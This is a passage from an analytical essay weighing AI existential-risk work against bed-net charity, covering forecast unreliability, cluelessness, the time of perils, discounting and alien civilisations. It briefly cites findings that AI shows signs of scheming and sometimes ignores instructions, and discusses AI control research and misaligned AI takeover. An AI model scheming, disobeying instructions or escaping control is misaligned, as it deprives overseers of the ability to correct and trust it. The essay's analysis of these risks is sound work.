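These calculations depend heavily on the size of the error, which titotal inferred from surveys. One of them was a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other and spent months trying, but few changed their minds.

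The extremes are much further apart. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of the question can change the answers almost as much. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people first read that lightning has a 1 in 300,000 chance of killing someone, then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude.

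One of titotal's explanations is that people mistake ignorance for a reason to avoid low numbers. In titotal's example, a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each. That was too low because a candidate who passes one stage is more likely to pass the next.

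The middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, well below titotal's two, though disagreement between experts is not the same as error. Averaging many people's estimates also cancels some of the error, as the commenter dan.pandori pointed out, but it cancels less when forecasters share more of their mistakes. If each person's error is two orders of magnitude and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25, the average of a large group has an error of one order of magnitude. The correlation may be higher than 0.25 among people who talk to each other and read the same books.

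Ord gives his estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of three, or half an order of magnitude. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds this surprisingly precise for such a topic. Under titotal's power law, an estimate of 5% shrinks only to a mean of 2.6% if Ord is right about his own accuracy, but to 0.0023% if his errors are as large as those in the simulation.

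### Whether AI risk is a random draw from a list

Before anyone makes an estimate, titotal's power law gives each threat a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%, so the chance that any of the 100 threats is that dangerous is about 1 in 1,000. Jack_S, another commenter, objected that the model therefore excludes serious threats almost by assumption and has no step for learning from evidence. The power law is the part of the argument that titotal thinks is most likely to be wrong. Wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but those laws relate small wars to large ones, not the danger of war to the danger of AI.

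Evidence specific to AI can move the prior a long way, but only if it is strong. To raise a 1 in 100,000 chance to even odds, the evidence must be about 100,000 times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is not. No single observation is that decisive, so the choice of reference class matters more. Humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which shows that they rarely cause extinction, but it has no such record with machines that can outthink people. A list full of natural hazards is therefore a poor guide to AI. A list of technologies that people once expected to end the world is a closer comparison. It gives some support to titotal, who notes that in 1999 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat and expected it by 2015.

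Suppose that, given this mixed record, someone's prior for AI is centred on 0.1% with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that experts' estimate of 5% has an error of the same size. The adjusted probability then has a median of 0.7% and a mean of about 2.5%. This correction is far smaller than titotal's, entirely because it replaces the power law and halves the error.

Another of titotal's claims is that a small group of early writers may have overestimated AI risk and passed the mistake on to the effective altruism movement and beyond, which would explain why different groups now rank AI highly. Jack_S finds this hard to believe, because several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked threats, and because experts such as Hinton belong to different intellectual traditions. He adds that recent findings on AI's hacking abilities, its usefulness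 for making pathogens and its signs of scheming support the older theoretical arguments. These findings show that AI can do harm and sometimes doesn't follow its instructions. They are weaker evidence about extinction, but they make AI look less like an arbitrary choice from a list of possible threats.

Jim Buhler raised a different problem, the lack of a prior that covers both causes. A new health programme will probably be about as effective as other health programmes, so a donor has a sensible prior for it. There is no similar reason to expect work on existential risk to be about as effective as health programmes, and Buhler would be surprised if it were not much better or much worse. Without a shared prior, a donor cannot use the formula to calculate how far to shrink a 5,000-fold advantage. Karnofsky replies to people who claim to have no prior that everyone has seen how their own actions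 turned out, which gives them at least some idea of what to expect. But that experience includes no evidence about the value of the next million years, so it is a better guide to how often ambitious projects fail than to how much is at stake if they succeed.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

Kapoor and Narayanan think no adjustment can fix the estimates. They list three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like a takeover by superintelligent AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. That works for asteroids, because astronomers know how often small ones strike and physicists can estimate how large one has to be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no such theory of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, but the tournament participants'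 written reasons contained much the same speculation as everyday conversations about AI.

A forecaster's track record does not help either, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives an estimate below 1%. Telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens can receive an infinite penalty, so cautious forecasters have a reason to give higher numbers. People who believe that AI will transform the world are also more likely to study it. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates, and should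 prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. If nobody knows the risk, policies should also work well if it turns out to be high. An unreliable estimate could be too low, and someone who finds 10% and 0.001% equally credible has an average estimate of about 5%.

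The argument is weaker against donors than against governments. Kapoor and Narayanan rely partly on the principle that a state must justify limits on people's freedom to those people, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A donor who funds safety research does not restrict anyone's freedom but still has to choose between projects, and doubts about the numbers do not determine which one to choose.

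### Cluelessness

Some philosophers go further and deny that there has to be one correct number, even for an individual donor. In earlier work of her own, Greaves discussed cluelessness, the lack of any grounds for saying whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad. Some unforeseeable effects are easy to set aside because they cancel out in expectation. Letting a car pass, for example, may change who meets whom and which children are born, but it is as likely to make the future better as worse. Effects are harder to set aside when there are reasons to expect large ones in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

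Saving children with bed nets, for example, affects the size of later populations, possibly in either direction, and a larger population could speed up innovation or put more strain on resources. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), Gregory Lewis observes that such effects are unlikely to cancel out and will probably outweigh the measurable ones. This makes even comparisons that look easy difficult. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about $5,000, while Make-A-Wish spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, according to *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen.

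Mogensen argues that two plausible ideas together imply that a donor need not prefer the malaria charity. The first is that people with very poor evidence should hold imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of one. The second is the maximality rule, which allows a person to choose any option unless some other option is better under every assignment in the set. If the set includes an assignment in which saving children has very bad long-run effects, the rule allows either donation. Mogensen suspects that one of the ideas is wrong, though he can't say which.

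The table applies the rule to AI risk work and bed nets. For a range of chances that $1 billion averts a catastrophe, it compares the result with the 200,000 lives that nets would save for the same money. The rows with 10^12 future lives correspond to a background risk of 1% per century.

| Chance that $1 billion averts a catastrophe | Future lives | Expected lives saved | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
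| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 | 10^14 | 1 million to 1 billion | AI risk work ahead |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 | 10^12 | 10,000 to 10 million | None |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 10^12 | 100,000 to 100 million | None |
| −1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10^14 | −500 million to 1 billion | None |
| −1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^14 | −5 billion to 10 billion | None |

In the third row, AI risk work is ten times as effective as in the second, but part of its range is still below 200,000, so the options remain unranked. A further tenfold gain would put the whole range above 200,000. In the last two rows, a negative chance means that the work makes a catastrophe more likely. Multiplying the effect would not rank the options there, because it would increase the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. Only evidence about whether the work raises or lowers the risk would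 help. The table also makes the options easier to rank by giving nets a single figure, although their long-run effects are uncertain too.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the ranges for AI risk work do include harm. His argument is about unawareness, which differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone who bets on a die doesn't know which side will come up but can list all six. Nobody can list all the possible futures of the universe, so any calculation has to include a catch-all category for those nobody has thought of, and there is little basis for giving that category a value.

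The possibilities people think of are not representative of the rest. People who want to act may notice more reasons to act, and communities pass on their founders' ideas. The known possibilities are also vague. A future in which "misaligned AI takes over" might leave humans nothing or 1% of the reachable universe, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to divide the probability between such versions.

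DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. This work could make companies complacent about those goals, speed up AI development or draw researchers away from something better. He therefore assumes that it could lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by up to two percentage points or raise it by up to one. He admits that he made these numbers up, but says any narrower range would be even more arbitrary. Even work that does lower the chance of a takeover might not improve the future, since it is unclear whether a universe settled by humans would be better than one settled by AI.

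Greaves and MacAskill considered imprecise probabilities and did not think they threatened the case for AI risk work. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which the work saves only one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how easily the work could backfire. The disagreement is therefore about whether the range of the work's expected value extends below zero, which does not depend on the number of future lives.

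His range seems too wide for some projects and reasonable for others. A rise of one percentage point or a fall of two would be an enormous effect for one research programme. For projects that might speed up AI development, people disagree about even the direction of the effect. A project to test existing models for dangerous abilities has fewer obvious ways to backfire, although DiGiovanni would answer that the problem is the ways people have not noticed.

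### Whether a donor can avoid weighing the possibilities

Donors who refuse to name a probability still have to decide where to give, and their choice implies one. If there are 10^12 future lives, a donor who chooses nets over AI risk work acts like someone who thinks $1 billion has less than a 1 in 5 million chance of averting a catastrophe. Greaves describes a response along these lines, in which each person settles on probabilities by whatever means they have and then compares expected values as usual. The forum post *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* quotes and defends this response.

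In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that people should not always do so. Sometimes the evidence does not determine whether one outcome is more likely than another. A person who has to act can then choose for other reasons, such as a duty to people who need help now, without believing that the choice has the best total consequences. The 1 in 5 million figure describes what a person who maximised expected value would have to believe, so it does not apply to a donor who chooses for these other reasons.

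Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that imprecise probabilities allow people to turn down a sure gain. Consider two bets on the same event, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, while the second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But for someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. The maximality rule allows them to refuse each bet and give up the certain $5. Defenders of imprecision answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together and take both. This secures the $5, but it means that people can't apply the rule to each choice separately, and donors rarely see all their choices at once.

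Choosing the limits of a range can be as arbitrary as choosing a single number. The post *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, yet the maximality rule lets the most extreme probability in the set block a ranking. In the second row of the table, raising the lower limit from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 4 million would put AI risk work ahead, even if almost nobody took the excluded values seriously.

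Lewis proposes keeping the single number but treating it as fragile, meaning that new evidence would probably change it a great deal. A donor can still use a fragile estimate to rank two options today, but its fragility is a reason to do more research before committing large sums. This approach fits the baseline example better than suspending judgment does, as long as the donor has some reason to expect the work to do more good than harm. If DiGiovanni is right that the donor has no such reason, the impartial case fails for AI risk work and also for bed nets, whose long-run effects are just as hard to foresee.

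## How long the benefits last: falling risk, persistence and discount rates

Preventing an AI catastrophe helps future generations only until some other disaster ends humanity. In the baseline example with 10^14 future lives, a constant background risk of 20% per century lowered the advantage of AI risk work over bed nets from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of about 2.

The effect is larger still if people settle space, because many more people then live in later centuries than in earlier ones. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, finds that lowering a yearly risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million raises the value of preventing extinction by more than 17 orders of magnitude. Most other inputs, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, change the result only in proportion.

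### The time of perils

Thorstad showed with his basic model that if risk stays constant, even abolishing it for this century adds only one century of value. So people who think that risk is high today and that reducing it is enormously valuable usually expect risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many worlds where a civilisation invents technologies that could destroy it and either learns to limit them or dies.

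*High risk, low reward* makes the time of perils hypothesis precise with three numbers: the risk per century during the perils (r), the number of perilous centuries including this one (N), and the risk per century afterwards (q). If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and each century of human life is worth v, the gain is:

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q) ÷ q

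The term before the plus sign is never more than fv. The term after it can be very large, but only if N is small and q is very low. With a risk of 20% per century for two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the later risk is 0.1% per century, and 160 centuries if it is 0.01%.

The table applies this idea to the baseline example, with ten billion lives per century for up to a million years. It shows the advantage over bed nets if total risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

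| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 400 | 210 | 69 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 3,200 | 2,500 | 1,300 | 430 | 48 | 2 |

To keep the advantage above 1,000, risk has to fall about 400-fold afterwards if this is the last perilous century, and about 1,200-fold if there are five. If there are fifty, the later risk hardly matters, because humanity has only a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving them all.

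The low risk also has to last. If risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries but returns to 20% ten thousand years later, the advantage is 40 instead of 400.

A donor does not need to be confident that risk will fall, for the reason Chappell gave about averaging over models. If the donor assigns 10% credence to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, and 90% to a constant risk of 20%, the average advantage is 42. The quality of the arguments for a fall in risk therefore matters mainly because it determines whether that credence should be 10% or far smaller.

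### Reasons to expect risk to fall

Sagan blamed the danger on power growing faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience as it matures. Thorstad doubts that these virtues would reduce risk nearly enough. Unity could help because a country acting alone has too little reason to protect the world, since most of the people it would protect live elsewhere. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, and even a country with 5% would represent only twenty times as many interests if it united with everyone else. If risk also fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, the baseline advantage would still be limited to 50. More patient governments might do more for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

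Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more specific mechanism, in an economic model where some people produce goods to consume and others produce safety:

risk = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety^β

Here ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so the best policy moves more and more labour and research into safety. If ε is not much larger than β, risk may rise for a while but then falls exponentially towards zero.

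A fall in risk towards zero is worth much more than a fall to a fixed low level. If risk started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and the baseline advantage would be about 4,000.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several doubts. Most people who think existential risk is high blame new technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens, rather than consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. And the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay. This last doubt seems the most serious, since people usually fund AI risk work because they think society neglects it.

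Space settlement is another common reason for optimism. It protects well against dangers that strike one place at a time. If ten planets each faced an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about 1 in 10 million. But if another danger had a 1% chance of destroying all ten together, the chance of losing them all would be about 1%.

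Some of the worst dangers are shared in this way. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, points out that misaligned AI or a harmful ideology could spread between planets at the speed of light, and quotes Ord's view that unaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. Settlement clearly protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Tarsney considers these minor compared with AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. Settlement would also have to come soon, because after twenty centuries at 20% risk per century, even a drop to 0.01% leaves an advantage of only 48.

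Advanced AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad attributes this argument to Bostrom but leaves it aside as too large for his paper. This argument is probably the most important one for AI risk work. If people avoid an AI catastrophe, they may well have very capable systems that do what they intend, and such systems could detect new pathogens or help countries verify treaties. Avoiding a pandemic, by contrast, may still leave the dangers of AI ahead. However, capable AI could also help people design new weapons, and rival states might not let any one entity take control.

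History gives little reason to expect existential risk to fall. As Tarsney notes, the existential risks that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, so future technologies may bring risks that nobody can imagine now. But a risk of 20% in every century for thousands of years is also a strong prediction. A moderate credence in a large fall seems reasonable, but none of these arguments shows that risk will fall a thousandfold.

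### Tarsney's model of growth and risk

Tarsney compares two ways for a foundation to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14. He gets this figure by assuming that humanity could raise that chance by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour. He thinks the result is almost certainly far too low, and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

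The model includes only benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now. From then on, Earth produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. People also spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach supports 300 million more people. The number of stars they have reached grows with the cube of time, because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius.

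What works against this growth is the possibility of a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. A later catastrophe would be one such event. Another would be the arrival of a different civilisation that takes humanity's place. If these events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the value of the grant is:

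2 × 10^-14 × the sum over future years of (value in year t × e^(−rt))

However low r is, the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than the number of stars grows, so the total is finite. Over much of the range, the total is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ r⁴. Three of the four powers arise because the number of stars grows with the cube of time, and adding up the years contributes the fourth.

| Rate of nullifying events per year | Chance per century | Value of the grant compared with public health |
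|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.0003 |
| 0.0135% | 1.34% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 47 million |
| 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 450 billion |

Existential risk work does more good if the chance of a nullifying event is below about 1.34% per century. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% per century has to expect it to fall about fifteenfold to reach that threshold. Tarsney considers a rate above the threshold possible but on the high side. He also concludes that the benefits may be less remote than longtermists often suggest. At a rate of 0.001% a year, nearly all the benefits arrive within one or two million years.

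The fourth power makes the threshold insensitive to the other inputs. If the grant removed ten times as much risk, the threshold would be only 1.8 times as high. The baseline example assumes that $1 million removes 500,000 times as much risk as in Tarsney's calculation. With that figure, existential risk work comes out ahead at any risk below about 20% per century, even if the risk also applies during the first thousand years.

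Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry's main criticisms include the omission of risk from those first thousand years. They argue that a sceptic who doubts that anyone can predict effects ten years ahead will not accept a thousand years of persistence before the discounting starts. The omission changes the arithmetic little near the threshold, because humanity has an 87% chance of surviving ten centuries at a risk of 1.34% per century. Their deeper objection is that nobody has evidence about what a grant does over such a period, and changing r does not address that.

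Thorstad questions the speed of settlement instead. People rarely leave a new country while it still has plenty of land and work, so he assumes that settlers spend a thousand years filling a planet before moving to the next star, about five light years away. This lowers the speed from 10% to 0.5% of the speed of light, and the threshold from 1.34% to about 0.145% per century. At a risk of 1.34%, public health is then about 4,700 times as valuable as existential risk work (Thorstad gives 500, which appears too low).

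A thousand years per planet may be too long, because the most adventurous settlers set the pace. But the lower threshold shows how much the case for settling space depends on safety. Someone who starts from a 20% risk now has to expect it to fall almost 140-fold.

If people never leave Earth, Tarsney's threshold drops to about 1 in 800,000 per century, and he thinks it takes a lot of optimism to believe the rate is below that. The inputs matter much more here because the threshold is proportional to them instead of to their fourth root. If the grant removes 5,000 times as much risk and the Solar System supports a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold rises to 0.6% a year, or about 45% per century.

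Tarsney argues for minimum probabilities rather than a single rate. He argues that people should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to large-scale space settlement and, if it happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate of one event per million years or less. Those two probabilities alone make the grant 47 times as valuable as public health. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, so anyone who rejects fanaticism has reason to distrust the estimate.

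### Comparing twenty possible futures

Tarsney varies the rate of risk but keeps it constant over time. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, also varies the path that risk takes. He combines four risk profiles with five ways in which the value of each year might grow:

- Under constant risk, the danger never changes.
- Under the time of perils, risk is high at first and then drops to a low level.
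- With two "great filters", risk drops, rises again for a second dangerous period, and then drops for good.
- Under decaying risk, the danger declines gradually.

In each case, he calculates the value of lowering the yearly risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023. Under logistic growth, the value of a year rises quickly and then levels off at a very high cap.

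| Risk profile | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 180 | 55,000 | 8,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 150 | 44,000 | 7,000 |
| Decaying risk | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 200 |

The highest figure is about 110 million times the lowest, or eight orders of magnitude greater. Neither falling risk nor growth produces most of this difference by itself. Moving from constant risk to the time of perils multiplies the value by 18 if every year is worth the same, but by more than 160,000 with cubic growth. A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. Decaying risk gives almost the same results as constant risk, so with these settings the decline is too small or too slow to add much value.

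The table gives no probabilities for its twenty futures, and an average over them depends mainly on the largest figures. With equal weights, the average is about 5,800, and 86% of it comes from the two futures that combine cubic growth with a large fall in risk. In a talk on this research, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) concludes that steering humanity towards one of the better futures might matter more than mere survival. That is plausible if anyone knows how to do it, but the models assume the growth paths and do not estimate how far a donor could influence them.

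Muñoz Morán also varies persistence, the number of years a reduction in risk lasts. A law that the next government repeals might reduce risk for five years, while a physical defence against asteroids might work for thousands. With constant risk and constant value, lengthening the effect from one year to 50 makes it 47 times as valuable, but lengthening it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than 50%. He suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, partly because someone else would often have done the same thing later.

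This kind of persistence is separate from how long humanity survives. If the main danger from AI comes during a single transition to superintelligence, work that lowers risk only in those few years could still protect the whole future. But if other researchers would have made the same discovery before the transition began, the work has no lasting effect. Later generations can undo social reforms, or might have adopted them anyway, so Tarsney suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than changing institutions or values.

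### What a discount rate stands for

Economists usually reduce the weight of later benefits by a fixed percentage each year. For benefits measured in money, the standard formula is:

discount rate = pure time preference + yearly chance of extinction + (income growth × how quickly extra income loses value)

The part in brackets reflects rising wealth. If people in 2100 are much richer than people today, an extra $100 will do less for them. That is a good reason to discount future money, but being richer does not make a person's survival less important, so a comparison of lives saved should leave out the part in brackets.

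Pure time preference gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, or about 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now. Most moral philosophers who have written on the question reject pure time preference, and the economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible in 1928. Other economists include it. William Nordhaus used 1.5% a year in his climate models, largely to match the interest rates that people accept when they save and borrow.

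Interest rates show how people trade off benefits within their own lives, which is weak evidence about how much other people's lives should count. A better defence of discounting is that people have special duties to their own generation and their children's. But such duties would justify extra weight for a few generations, not a discount that keeps compounding for a million years.

The risk of extinction is the least controversial reason to discount future benefits, since nobody would be alive to receive them. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year reflects only this risk, because his review rejected pure time preference. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, that rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Tarsney (2019) explained in a talk that the rate of nullifying events in his model works in much the same way.

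With a constant population, a yearly discount rate of 1% makes the whole future worth the same as 100 undiscounted years, and a rate of 0.1% makes it worth 1,000. The arithmetic is the same whether the rate represents extinction risk or pure time preference, but the argument for the rate differs, because evidence can change an estimate of extinction risk but cannot show how much later people matter. Thorstad suggests in *High risk, low reward* that high extinction risk reduces the need for controversial forms of discounting. High risk can then keep estimates from becoming astronomical without giving anyone less weight.

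### Why the corrections overlap

A discount rate of 0.1% shortens a future of a million years to the equivalent of 1,000, which removes three orders of magnitude. A constant extinction risk of 20% per century shortens it to about 450 years, which removes 3.3. Someone who multiplied the two corrections would conclude that less than six months of the future remained. The right method is to add the yearly rates:

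effective years = 1 ÷ (yearly extinction risk + yearly discount rate)

A risk of 20% per century is about 0.223% a year. Adding the 0.1% discount rate gives a combined rate of 0.323% a year, which makes the total value equivalent to about 310 years of benefits. The discount rate then removes less than a third of the remaining value, rather than 99.9%. The table shows other combinations for the baseline example.

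| Extinction risk per century | Discount rate per year | Effective years | Advantage over bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| None | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 |
| None | 1% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | None | 100,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 990 | 5 |
| 20% | None | 450 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 310 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1% | 82 | 0.4 |

Discounting therefore matters most to people who expect a safe future. A 0.1% discount rate changes little if risk stays at 20% per century, but if risk falls to 0.1%, it cuts the estimated value by two orders of magnitude, which is most of what the fall in risk would have added. To keep that value, someone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis also has to reject even a very low rate of pure time preference.

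A related mistake is to use Stern's 0.1% rate in a model that includes extinction risk separately. The rate already represents that risk, so the model would count it twice.

Some corrections do reduce the estimate by their full factor, even when combined with others. Halving the population in every year halves the value of the future, whatever the risk or discount rate, and halving the amount of risk that a grant removes halves the value of the grant. Thorstad's correction for slower space settlement works similarly. Spreading at a twentieth of the speed means reaching 8,000 times fewer stars within the Milky Way by any given date, so the value of settling them falls 8,000-fold even after a correction for extinction risk.

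## What would fill the universe without humanity: aliens, later species and AI

In the baseline example, an AI catastrophe destroys all the value of the future. That is right only if nobody else would make good use of what humanity left behind. If another civilisation later settled the same planets and lived equally well there, the total view would count much less as lost:

loss = value of humanity's future − value of what others would do with the same resources

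If humanity went extinct, aliens, a later species on Earth or the AI systems that displaced humanity could still create value. If they would produce 64% as much as humanity would have, extinction destroys only 36% of the future's value, and preventing it is worth about a third of what the baseline example assumes.

### How common spacefaring civilisations are

Nobody has seen any sign of aliens, which limits how common expansionist ones can be. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a simple model of probes that copy themselves and spread from galaxy to galaxy. In this model, probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. If the probes travelled at close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

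Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from the puzzle that humanity looks strangely early. They assume that evolving a technological species requires several "hard steps", each of which takes far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is then proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a technological species. Some small stars will shine for thousands of times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future.

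Their explanation is a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand fast, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so a species like humanity can only appear before they arrive. The model has three inputs:

- Earth's history suggests the number of hard steps, with six as a middle estimate.
- Humanity's date serves as a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin.
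- The empty sky implies fast expansion. A civilisation that spreads at more than about three quarters of the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers see it coming.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and humanity could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Biologists dispute the first input. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. On such a view, complex life may have appeared late because Earth's environment took billions of years to become suitable for it. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older model, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of the empty sky, which is that intelligence almost never arises. The third input depends on aliens being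 easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes machines that spread without harvesting energy on a visible scale. If aliens could spread this way, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence of an empty universe.

### What humanity's existence implies

Humanity's own existence might also be evidence that civilisations are common, but philosophers disagree about how to use it. Under the self-indication assumption, people should give more credence to universes that contain more observers like themselves. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, so their existence is not evidence against a universe with only one civilisation.

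Kipping shows what the self-indication assumption does in the simplest case. Suppose that civilisations like humanity arise in proportion to the rate λ at which galaxies launch probes, and only in regions that the probes have not reached. The number of such civilisations is then proportional to:

λ × e^(−kλ)

Here k depends on how fast and for how long the probes have spread. The expression is small when λ is low, because few civilisations arise, and when λ is high, because little empty space is left. It peaks when probes have filled about 63% of the universe. The assumption therefore favours a universe about as crowded as it can be, given that we see no aliens.

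Lukas Finnveden reached a similar result in 2019 with a more detailed model. He began with a very wide range for the share of planets that produce a civilisation able to travel between galaxies. The absence of aliens on Earth ruled out high values, and the self-indication assumption ruled out most low ones. He then simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light. On average, Earth's descendants would be the first to reach only 5% of the reachable universe, the part they could get to before cosmic expansion carries it away. Without them, other civilisations would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and the remaining 36% would stay empty.

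*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) presents the most comprehensive of these models. The chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is below 0.1% under the self-indication assumption, but 85–89% under the self-sampling assumption with Cook's middle set of starting probabilities. Hanson and colleagues also implicitly use the self-sampling assumption, but Cook's model does not reproduce their result under it. The difference depends largely on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can, aliens are likely even under the self-sampling assumption. Otherwise, humanity is not especially early, and grabby aliens are not needed to explain its timing.

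Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, treat humanity as one observed case in a statistical count, so theories that make even one civilisation extremely unlikely fit the evidence badly. This reduces the share of their combinations of assumptions that predict fewer than one civilisation in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. If the expected number is exactly one, the chance that others exist is 42%. But other civilisations in the observable universe may make little difference to what happens near Earth, because the region humanity could ever affect is only about 4.5% of that volume by Cook's figures.

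### How much others would recover

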